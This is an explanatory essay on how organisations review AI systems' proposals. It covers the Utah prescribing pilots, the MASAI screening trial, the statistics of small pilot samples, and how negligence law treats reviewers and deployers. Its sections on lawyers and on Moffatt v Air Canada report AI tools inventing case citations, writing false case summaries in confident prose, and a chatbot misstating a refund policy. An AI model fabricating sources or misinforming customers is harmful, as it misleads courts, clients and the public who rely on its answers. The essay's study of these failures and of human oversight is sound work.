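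Utah regulators apply similar reasoning when they decide which medical uses of AI a company may test. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires more evidence as the possible harm becomes greater and harder to undo. Its prescribing pilots exclude controlled substances, emergency care and patients whose condition is unstable. The acne pilot run by Nolla Health also has "hard stops", fixed rules that block a case or send it to a physician regardless of the system's confidence. These rules cover patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and those who have severe acne or a known reason to avoid a drug.

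In the UK, the 800 suspensions that skipped review would also need the legal safeguards for solely automated decisions.

### Errors the system makes confidently

If the agency reviews only the less certain proposals, it will miss all 20 wrong ones among the other 800. Better confidence scores may not help. Suppose the system gives each of the 800 a 97.5% chance of being right, and 780 of them are right. The scores are accurate on average, but the 20 wrong proposals have the same score as the 780 right ones, so no cut-off can separate them.

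Sometimes the cause of an error also makes the system more confident. Suppose the tax office has attached a stranger's large salary to a claimant's record, and the model therefore returns a 99% probability of ineligibility. The file resembles the agency's clearest cases, and it doesn't include the payslip that would show the claimant's real income.

Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah may have this weakness. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) notes that some medicines on Doctronic's list need blood tests for safe use, including levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure. It quotes researchers who found nothing in the public material showing that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. They wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A patient whose last blood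 test was alarming could answer every question correctly, and the request would look routine.

The company reports 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. But according to Nonalgorithmic, the data it gave to the state include 13 cases that raised safety concerns, in which the system was ready to renew and both reviewing physicians disagreed. The article doesn't say how many renewals they reviewed, so readers can't calculate an error rate from it.

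Gaube and colleagues distinguish *handover*, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, from *error detection*, in which a person has to notice that an output is inadequate. Routing by confidence provides only handover. To find confident errors, a deployer needs other reasons to send a case to a person:

- **Conflicting records.** Utah's pilots escalate a case if the patient's identity or record doesn't match. The benefits agency could do the same whenever two sources give different incomes, however confident the score.
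- **A request from the person affected.** Patients in the Utah pilots can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason. They may know something that isn't in the data, although this helps only those who realise that something is wrong.
- **A random sample.** A 10% sample of the agency's 800 more certain proposals would contain about two wrong ones a week, and reviewers with a 40% catch rate would find about one. After two months the agency would have about seven examples to check for a common cause.

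Deployers also have a reason to limit these routes, since every case that goes to a person costs money. The Utah Office of AI Policy says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less.

### One radiologist or two

MASAI, the Swedish trial in which AI helped radiologists find more breast cancers, was also a large test of routing. In standard practice, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the trial an AI system scored each examination, and those with lower scores went to one radiologist and those with higher scores to two. The system also helped the radiologists look for cancers. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 53,043 women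 to this arrangement and 52,872 to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

A radiologist still read every scan, so one person had a chance to find a cancer even if the system gave it a low score. Releasing low-score scans unread would have removed that chance. ecancer, an oncology news service, reported in January 2026 that interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload. That reduces two readings per scan to an average of about 1.1, so most women in the AI group had a single reader.

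The main risk was that this single reader would miss cancers that a second would have found. Gommers and colleagues therefore counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. This is a stronger test than whether the radiologist and AI agree, because it includes cancers that both missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers set out to show only that the new arrangement was not appreciably worse, and they did.

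According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the share of cancers detected rose from 73.8% to 80.5% overall. It rose more for women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, from 60% to 71.1%.

The detection rates and the number of interval cancers together imply that radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening in the AI group and about 260 in the other, a difference of nearly 80. Yet the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm.

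The trial gave radiologists help with detection and also changed their share of the scans. The help may have let them catch cancers that single reading would otherwise have missed, so a hospital that copied the routing without the help could not count on the same results. The benefits agency would have an even weaker basis for copying the scheme, because it has no equivalent of an interval cancer to reveal the errors that everyone missed.

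### What 100 or 500 patients can show

Utah's acne pilot reduces review over time instead of sorting cases by score. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. The company's account, in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), differs in some details from the one in ASCO AI in Oncology, and the state's description mostly matches the company's. In the first stage, which lasts at least four weeks, two physicians, rather than one, independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, which lasts at least eight weeks and covers up to 500 patients, a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, physicians review 10% of cases each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect.

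Suppose the first 100 patients come to no serious harm. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^100. At a rate of 3% that chance is about 5%, so a clean record is good evidence that the rate is below 3%, but little evidence that it is much lower. Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* cases without an event.

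| Patients with no serious harm | Highest plausible rate of harm | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A system that seriously harmed one patient in every 1,000 would therefore probably get through the first two stages without harming anyone. If 100,000 people then used it, about 100 would suffer that harm.

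These figures assume that reviewers notice every harmful mistake. If they notice only 60% of them, a harmful mistake rate of 5% is consistent with 100 apparently clean cases, and a rate of 1% with 500. Some harms also appear only after a stage has ended.

In the pilot, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state to move to the next stage. If each of the first 100 patients gets one prescription, the system can meet the agreement requirement with up to five disagreements. A system that physicians would disagree with 10% of the time in the long run has about a 6% chance of meeting it by luck. A system good enough to meet the standard, with a long-run disagreement rate of 4%, has about a one in five chance of failing. Testing on 100 patients can reveal a bad system, but it can't reliably distinguish a good one from one that falls just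 short.

The Utah Office of AI Policy also requires that the system miss no hard stops. Only patients who should trigger a stop can test this. If 5% of 500 patients should, that gives only 25 cases. Even if the system catches all 25, it could still plausibly miss as many as 11% of such patients in future. The company could learn much more by testing the stops on a few thousand invented patients before launch, but that wouldn't help with facts the system never receives. For example, the stop for pregnancy can't protect a patient who doesn't yet know she is pregnant.

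These numbers may be good enough for a skin cream, since most mistakes will cause irritation or leave the acne untreated, and the patient can stop using it. Doctronic's renewals include drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and heart failure, where a mistake can be much worse. The list has about 190 medicines, so an error specific to one drug might never have come up in the 250 prescriptions that physicians originally had to review. The state now requires physicians to review 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines, but even a clean record would be consistent with a harm rate of 1.2% in any one group.

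The early stages matter less if the state can tighten review again. Utah's rules for the acne pilot require the company to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, which immediately pauses automatic prescribing and returns every case to a physician. Later patients can provide evidence that the first 500 could not. But this depends on someone connecting the harm to the prescription, which is easy with a burning rash and much harder if a patient on a heart drug collapses three months after a renewal.

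## What care must a person take before acting on a proposal?

When someone acts on a wrong proposal and harms another person, the injured person will often sue for negligence, the part of the law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a *duty of care* (a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them), that the defendant breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026) argues that American courts will apply the same basic elements to decisions made with AI.

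Suppose a physician approves an AI system's proposal to renew a heart drug without opening the patient's latest blood test, which shows dangerously high potassium. The physician owes the patient a duty of care, and probably breached it if a competent physician would have checked the test. The patient has a strong negligence claim if the high potassium then causes a collapse, but the claim fails if the collapse has an unrelated cause, however careless the approval was. The patient has to prove each element of the claim on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not.

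A reviewer who approves a wrong proposal is legally negligent only if they failed to meet the *standard of care*, usually the care that a reasonably competent person in the same role would have taken. This standard doesn't depend on the reviewer's own abilities, so a newly qualified physician can't use inexperience as an excuse.

### How courts judge professionals

Judges know little about medicine or engineering, so they assess a professional's care largely by what other professionals do. In the leading English case, *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy because the hospital had neither given him relaxant drugs nor held him down. Doctors disagreed at the time about whether to do either. The hospital was not negligent, because a doctor meets the standard of care by following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper.

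But a whole profession can have bad habits. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, added that the professional opinion must have a logical basis and that the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. Courts can reject expert opinion on this ground, though they seldom do. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites *Marriott* (1999), in which a family doctor had not sent a man with a head injury back to hospital. The chance of a serious problem was small, but the possible harm was so grave that leaving him at home was not logically defensible.

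American courts also compare professionals with their peers. Clark Hill's *Navigating the AI Revolution* explains that an architect or engineer must be as careful as other competent practitioners but need not use the best technology available. Some states also protect a doctor who follows one of two respected schools of thought, a rule similar to *Bolam*.

The nearest American equivalent of *Bolitho* comes from shipping. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. American courts have rarely applied this reasoning to doctors.

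All these tests compare a reviewer with other fallible people. Even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment misread most mammograms when the advice was wrong. If most competent radiologists would have accepted the same wrong suggestion, a patient will struggle to prove negligence from the missed cancer alone. The patient has a better chance if they can show that the radiologist skipped a step others take, such as comparing the image with the previous one.

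### What the UK's Legal Statement asks of professionals

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* on 7 July 2026. The taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports, clarifies how English law applies to new technology. Its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement covers only non-deliberate harm under private law, which governs claims between people or organisations, so it doesn't set out the public-law rules on how a benefits agency must reach its decisions.

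The statement does not bind courts, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out. It may still influence them. English judges have adopted the UKJT's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

According to passages quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, a professional should investigate an AI system properly before using it for client work, especially if it is new or comes from an untested supplier. They should make sure someone has tested it enough to show it suits the task. They must be able to explain to clients, at least "in broad terms", how it works. They must also oversee its output, which may include looking for errors and biases. Someone who fails to do so is "likely to be found negligent".

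A family doctor who uses an AI system to assess photographs of moles would need to know whether anyone had tested it on skin like the patient's and what it tends to miss, but not how a neural network adjusts its weights. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises doctors who consult chatbots to record why they used the tool, what they asked, how the answer fitted the patient and why they agreed with it.

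The statement sets no minimum time or number of checks. It describes reasonable care as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", so a court will usually need experts to explain what a competent person would have done. Guidance from professional bodies will also count, but Vandercruyssen and Drawbell warn in *The evolving standard* that following it is not a complete defence, because under *Bolitho* the guidance itself must be logical. If a doctor reasonably relies on an output that turns out to be wrong, the doctor may not have breached their duty, and Clyde & Co expects the patient to consider a claim against the developer instead.

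### Can it be negligent not to use AI?

The UKJT also says that a professional can be negligent for failing to use AI. It treats AI like any other tool, so the test is whether a reasonable professional of similar rank and specialism would have used it. Its examples include a radiologist who does not use an effective system for detecting tumours, and an auditor with more transactions than people could realistically check for fraud. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell, who worked from the draft statement, add to the radiologist example the conditions that the system is available at reasonable cost and improves detection.

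The UKJT's example for lawyers is a solicitor who doesn't tell a client that AI could help review a very large set of documents. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell cite a 2025 ruling in which the Competition Appeal Tribunal declined to treat AI-assisted document review as necessarily experimental when it supplements human review and someone controls its quality, though the tribunal did not require anyone to use it.

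A professional may have good reasons not to use a particular tool, such as confidentiality, cost, unreliability or a client's instructions. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell advise thinking these reasons through at the time, since a general objection to AI will be less convincing if the professional comes up with it after being sued. In Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation*, the economist Anton Korinek says that using AI is on its way to becoming part of the standard of care in US medicine but is "not quite there yet". He thinks that would take professional guidelines and clear evidence that AI is better.

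A patient who proves that a doctor should have used AI must also prove that it would have helped. Suppose a system finds 40% of the tumours that radiologists miss. If there is no other evidence, the claim fails, because the system would probably have missed this patient's tumour too. If the system finds 60%, the patient has a better argument, although courts are reluctant to decide causation from statistics alone. Someone may be able to run the same version of the system on the stored scan and see what it reports. Such a test is much harder with a chatbot, because its answer depends on what the doctor would have typed. A lawyer quoted in New England Biz Law Update (2026) gives this difficulty as one reason American claims over a failure to use AI had not yet appeared.

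### Lawyers who did not check

The clearest rulings on checking AI output come from cases about lawyers' duties to the court where, unlike in negligence claims, nobody had to prove that a client lost money. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister argued that the law required a council to house a man while it reviewed its decision about him, although the statute says only that it "may" do so. She also cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor relied on research that his client had done with AI.

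The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them to advise clients or argue in court. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible when they rely on a trainee's work. The court can respond to breaches of the duty with public criticism, which will rarely be enough on its own, with costs orders, or, in the worst cases, with a referral to the police. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure their lawyers comply.

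A lawyer can avoid citing an invented case by looking up its name, which takes a minute or two. That check would not have caught the errors in *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), a First-tier Tribunal case, because the cases cited were real. HMRC, the UK tax authority, had asked the tribunal to strike out Elden's appeal, which would have ended it without a full hearing. His accountants replied with AI-generated summaries of cases that supposedly showed why the tribunal should refuse.

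The case *Hok* is about penalties for late payroll returns, as the keywords on its first page show, but one summary described it as warning tribunals not to strike out appeals lightly. The judge wrote that "no human being competent to summarise case law" could have produced that summary. She also read two other cases in full, nine and 11 pages long, and found their summaries inaccurate. The accountants at first stood by their summaries. They later admitted using AI but blamed the errors on human editing under time pressure. The judge did not strike out the appeal, but she held that "the human who relies on its use bears the responsibility for the accuracy".

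A person keeps that responsibility even when they use a specialist product or a colleague is involved. Legal Futures' *Law firm that cited fake AI-generated cases to pay wasted costs* describes a solicitor who blamed an administrator for false citations. He said she had used an AI feature in widely used legal software, checked nothing and signed the application in his name without his knowledge. The judge found his explanation inadequate and both his and the firm's conduct improper, unreasonable and negligent. Tribunals expect less of people without training. ICAEW's *Use of AI criticised in tax case* reports that a taxpayer who relied on fictitious AI material was not "highly culpable", because he may not have realised it was invented.

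American lawyers have more flexible guidance. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) says that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their AI tools can and can't do, and that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants AI to summarise a large number of contracts can first test it on a smaller set, comparing the summaries with the originals. If the summaries are accurate, the lawyer doesn't have to read every remaining contract. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own rules.

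The opinion and *Ayinde* deal with different risks. A mistake in one contract summary among hundreds may matter little, but a single invented case can mislead a judge. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a decision about a person counts as human only if someone reviews that decision, so testing a sample is not enough.

### A doctor who disagrees with a better system

A lawyer can check whether a case exists by looking it up, but a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic system often has no such source and must decide whether to trust the system or their own judgement.

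Suppose, as in the earlier hospital example, that the system diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and the doctor 80%. If there are only two possible diagnoses and the two make mistakes independently, they will disagree on 26 of every 100 patients. The system will be right in 18 of those cases and the doctor in eight. A doctor who always deferred to the system would therefore get ten more diagnoses right than one who never did, but would also discard eight correct diagnoses of their own.

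Some legal scholars expect the law to require reliance on machines that outperform people on average. Michael Froomkin and colleagues argued in 2019 that once machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis, "malpractice law will require the use of the superior technology" in some areas of medicine. English courts could reach the same result under *Bolitho* by deciding that it is illogical to ignore a system that makes half as many mistakes. The evidence on overrides also supports deference in some settings. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied would have done better to follow the algorithm.

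Berz argues against a general duty to defer. She is writing about systems that find patterns in medical data, rather than chatbots, and makes several objections:

- **The doctor may not know how often the system is wrong in practice.** A system can do well in tests and badly with unusual patients. Berz cites a study in which widely used hospital models missed up to two thirds of critical injuries.
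- **A system that beats the average doctor may not beat this one.** To prove negligence, a claimant would have to show that the system's advantage applied to this patient and this doctor. Developers rarely publish figures that would settle the point.
- **A better average can hide worse results for some people.** A system may be less accurate for patients with rare conditions or from groups with little representation in its training data. A duty to defer could expose them to more errors so that other patients benefit.
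- **Doctors must be able to give reasons.** If the doctor can't find out why a system made a recommendation, a duty to follow it separates legal responsibility from professional judgement.

The objection about individual doctors is stronger as an argument about proof in court than as advice to doctors. Few doctors have reliable figures for their own accuracy, so a doctor who assumes they are better than average has no more evidence than one who assumes they are worse. But the claimant must prove the case, so a court will resolve this uncertainty in the doctor's favour.

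Berz's demand for reasons is also open to challenge. Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they do. She replies that current approval rules for AI don't give doctors the same assurance as drug trials. That is a good answer for a system tested only by its developer on old records, but it is less persuasive for one tested in a large randomised trial, as in Swedish breast screening. Even that trial, though, tested radiologists working with AI, not radiologists who had to obey it.

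Berz would accept a duty to engage with a system's recommendations under certain conditions. Regulators must have approved the system, and a respected body must have endorsed it for the purpose. In England that could be the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments and technologies to use. The doctor must also have enough information to understand the system's limits and why it made the recommendation. If these conditions hold, a doctor who departs from the recommendation should be able to explain why. The doctor could say that the patient was unlike those the system was built for, or that the system had a documented bias, but a general feeling of unease would not be enough.

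Following a system can also be negligent. Berz imagines a doctor who orders no further tests because an AI system failed to flag a brain tumour. If NICE has endorsed the system, relying on it is normally reasonable. The doctor could still be at fault for ignoring a warning in the manual or symptoms that pointed to a tumour, or for using the system on a kind of patient it was not meant for. If the possible harm is grave and the system gives no reason for its answer, the doctor may have to investigate further.

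Doctors also have options besides deferring to the AI or overriding it. In the example with 26 disagreements, the doctor could order another test or ask a colleague to look at just those patients. Berz cites a study of about 2,100 written cases in which groups combining people and AI made more accurate diagnoses than either alone, because people and AI made different mistakes. A strict duty to defer would discard that advantage. In an emergency, though, there may not be time for a second opinion.

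The doctor may also wonder whether to tell the patient about the disagreement. Since *Montgomery* (2015), doctors in the UK must tell patients about significant risks and reasonable alternatives. Kennedys' *Are we moving towards a duty on clinicians to adopt artificial intelligence* notes that a later case, *McCulloch* (2023), lets doctors leave out alternatives they do not consider reasonable, if a responsible body of medical opinion supports that view. A doctor who rejects an AI system's proposal for sound clinical reasons might therefore not have to mention it. But if the system is known to work less well for patients like this one, Berz thinks the doctor may have to disclose that risk before relying on the system.

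### What mock jurors think

American juries often decide whether a doctor was negligent, so researchers have tested how ordinary people react to doctors who follow or reject AI advice. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer reported one such experiment in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Each of 2,000 US adults read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

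When the system recommended standard treatment, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly. When it recommended something unusual, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment got no similar benefit. Participants seem to have cared both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor followed the AI's advice.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI. About 73% did when an AI system had found the bleed and the radiologist had rejected its finding, and 50% did when the AI had missed it too. Participants tended to be more sympathetic to the radiologist if they knew how often the AI made mistakes.

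These participants read short descriptions on their own, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides and discusses the case. In England, a judge decides clinical negligence claims without a jury. Still, a radiologist who expects jurors to react like this has a reason to act on every AI finding, even doubtful ones. Some healthy patients will then have unnecessary scans, but they are much less likely to sue than a patient whose tumour the AI found and the radiologist dismissed.

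### How much checking is reasonable?

Checking takes time that a reviewer could spend on other cases, so reasonable care can't mean checking everything as thoroughly as possible. The best-known way to judge how much care is reasonable comes from another Learned Hand judgment, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was away. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If B is less than P × L, a person who skips the precaution is negligent.

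Few precautions prevent every loss, so it is better to compare the cost of a check with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose 5% of the benefits agency's proposals are wrong, a careful check finds 60% of the wrong ones, and each error costs £2,000. The check then prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.6 × £2,000 = £60 per proposal. If it takes half an hour of a reviewer's time at £40 an hour, it costs £20, so the agency should do it.

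| Share of proposals that are wrong | Cost of each error | Value of a check that finds 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £2,000 | £60 |
| 1% | £2,000 | £12 |
| 1% | £50,000 | £300 |
| 5% | £50 | £1.50 |

If the check costs £20, it is worth doing only in the first and third rows. So a system that rarely makes mistakes can still need careful checking if its mistakes are very harmful.

A second check is worth less than the first. If the second reviewer independently finds 60% of the errors that the first one missed, the second check is worth 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.6 × £2,000 = £24. If it costs £20, it barely pays for itself, and it loses money if the second reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the first. Wrongly rejecting good proposals would reduce the value of either check.

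Courts don't calculate Hand's formula, and Berz points out that it is not part of English law, although English judges weigh similar factors: how likely and how serious the harm would be, how hard it is to prevent, and how useful the activity is. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground. Batsmen had hit balls that far only about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. Berz suggests that a court could take a similar view when a useful AI system with reasonable safeguards occasionally makes a mistake.

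An American court reached the opposite result in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), where eye doctors had not tested a young woman for glaucoma and the disease damaged her sight. Doctors did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. The Washington Supreme Court still found the eye doctors negligent, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. If such a test cost $5, it would be justified under Hand's comparison once the harm from a missed case exceeded $125,000. Few other courts have overruled a medical custom in this way.

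The comparison depends on numbers that the reviewer often lacks. Berz argues that it can't produce a legal duty if nobody can estimate the risk of an AI error for a particular patient. This goes too far if it means abandoning the comparison, because some checks take so little effort that a rough estimate is enough. The accountants in *Elden* could have found their mistake about *Hok* by reading its first page. For checks that take more effort, the deployer can estimate the error rate from past cases, which an individual reviewer usually can't.

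The agency pays the £20 for the check, while the claimant bears most of the £2,000 loss. Hand's comparison includes both amounts, so the agency can't call a check too expensive merely because someone else gets the benefit. Reviewers may be unable to do the check if their employer gives them 12 seconds per file, which raises the question of whether the employer is itself liable.

### Instruments, juniors and experts

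Professionals have always relied on things and people they can't fully check. The UKJT compares AI to other tools. A doctor can trust a blood pressure monitor without taking it apart, as long as it is an approved device, used as the manual says and serviced, and the doctor repeats any reading that looks odd. This works because a monitor's errors are fairly predictable, and a technician can test it against a known pressure. An AI system, however, may be accurate for one patient and badly wrong for the next without visible signs of a fault. It may also recommend an action, which requires judging which mistakes are worse, whereas the monitor only measures.

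The High Court's comparison with a trainee assumes that the reviewer is better at the task than the system, which is no longer true of many doctors and diagnostic systems. A supervising solicitor reads a trainee's draft, checks the important points and remains responsible for it. But the solicitor can also ask the trainee how they reached an answer, and learn over time which tasks to trust them with. An AI system can invent a case in polished prose, where a trainee would usually admit to not knowing one. A supervisor who decides what to check by how well the draft is written will therefore check the wrong parts.

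A system that is better than its reviewer may resemble an outside expert, but it lacks some of the safeguards that make it reasonable to rely on one. A family doctor who chooses a qualified cardiologist and passes on the relevant facts can normally rely on the cardiologist's advice unless something seems wrong. The cardiologist can ask for a missing blood test, owes the patient a duty of care and can lose their licence. An AI system has no legal personality, as Clyde & Co notes, so the patient can't sue it. If it also has no access to laboratory results, as researchers feared with Doctronic's renewals in Utah, it may make a confident recommendation without the most important fact.

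According to the Law Gazette, a solicitor who adopts an AI-generated analysis has no less of a duty to verify it than if a colleague, an expert or the client had supplied it. The checks needed can still differ, because each source tends to make different mistakes. A solicitor might check only the reasoning in a colleague's analysis, but with AI the citations need checking too.

### Verifying a military target

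A commander who receives an AI system's proposal to attack a target owes a different duty from reasonable care in negligence. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Many states understand "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so a commander under fire may have to do less than one planning a strike days ahead. The United States has not joined the treaty, but its Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, as revised in July 2023, tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. In April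 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that Israeli officers had often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts must independently examine every target. If the report is accurate, it is hard to see how such a check could meet the treaty's standard when there was time for a longer one.

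## Who answers when a reviewed action causes harm?

A reviewer at the benefits agency opens a file that an AI system has marked "suspend payment", looks at it for less than a minute and approves the suspension. The tax office has attached a stranger's salary to the claimant's record, but the file also contains a payslip showing her real income. She goes eight weeks without money, loses her flat and develops depression, diagnosed by a psychiatrist. She could blame the reviewer, the agency that employs him or the company that developed the system.

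If the agency is a public body in England, she may not get to choose between them. In *Jones v Department of Employment* (1988), the Court of Appeal held that an official who had wrongly refused someone unemployment benefit owed that person no duty of care, partly because Parliament had provided a right of appeal. An appeal would recover this claimant's missing payments but not her flat. She could also complain to an ombudsman. If the reviewer did too little for the decision to count as human, the claimant might seek compensation under data protection law. The UKJT's statement on AI harms doesn't help here because, according to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, it excludes data protection and the use of AI by public authorities.

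Hospitals clearly owe their patients a duty of care, and private insurers have contracts with their customers. If a court decided that the agency owed the claimant a duty too, she would still need to show that someone had been careless.

### The reviewer and his employer

The reviewer is personally liable if he took less care than a competent reviewer would have. But people rarely sue an employee, because under English law an employer must pay for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This is called *vicarious liability*.

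Nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI system is not a legal person (Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability*, 2026). The claimant therefore has to show that a human was careless. If the reviewer ignored a payslip on the first page, the reviewer was careless and the agency pays. If the payslip was on page 40 and a competent reviewer would have missed it in the time available, the reviewer did nothing wrong and the agency is not vicariously liable.

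An agency that gets rid of its reviewers and lets the system suspend payments alone therefore loses the employees whose carelessness could make it vicariously liable. The claimant would have to look for an earlier mistake, such as a manager's decision to switch the system on without testing it.

In theory the agency could make the reviewer repay the damages. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver had injured his father, who worked for the same company, and the House of Lords held that the driver had to reimburse their employer. Insurers later agreed among themselves not to use this right unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. A reviewer has more reason to fear losing his job or, in a regulated profession, his licence.

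### Too little time, training or information

The agency can also be negligent in its own right. In *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority* (1989), a woman waited more than an hour for a senior doctor to deliver her second twin, because the hospital was on two sites and its system for summoning specialists had failed. The Court of Appeal held the authority liable for that failure.

The claimant could make a similar argument about the agency's staffing. Its five reviewers have about ten minutes per file. If a careful check takes half an hour, the agency needs about 14 reviewers for its 1,000 weekly files. By staying at five, it saves money but forgoes careful checks that, by the earlier estimate, are worth three times their cost. Most of that benefit would go to people like her.

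A public agency could reply that it has a fixed budget, and judges are reluctant to tell public bodies how to spend limited money. A private insurer would find that harder to argue, since it chose both the staffing and the number of proposals.

The reviewer's training and information matter too. The agency may have known for a month that mismatched tax records were causing wrong suspensions, while the reviewer saw only one file at a time. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UKJT expects courts to consider how a defendant chose and tested its AI model. Once Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies, a deployer's failure to train or support its reviewers could also help an injured person show that the deployer was careless.

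### Duties an organisation cannot hand over

Some organisations owe a *non-delegable duty*, which means they stay responsible for protecting someone even if they give the work to a competent outsider. For example, employers owe their staff a safe system of work, and hospitals owe their patients safe treatment. The UKJT added this subject only in its final statement, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026).

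The UKJT gives the example of a National Health Service (NHS) trust that buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. A&O Shearman explains that if a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust can be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The trust can then ask a court to make the developer contribute under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The patient doesn't have to work out which organisation was at fault before being paid.

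The leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), sets limits on this. A girl suffered a brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The Supreme Court held that a non-delegable duty can arise when a vulnerable person is in an organisation's care and the organisation hands over part of that care to someone else, who performs it negligently. The patient's claim is therefore less certain if the developer was careful and the tool made a mistake that even good tools make. The benefits claimant would struggle because, although she depends on the agency's money, she isn't in its care as a patient or schoolchild would be.

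### Moffatt v Air Canada

Companies have also tried to treat a system's output as someone else's responsibility. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline didn't give this discount after travel, and it refused to refund him.

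In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia took Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect Moffatt to check one page against another. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

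The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. English courts would probably reach a similar result. A&O Shearman reports the UKJT's view that a court is likely to attribute a chatbot's statements to a business that presents it as speaking with the business's authority. A clear warning that nobody has checked the answers may change that.

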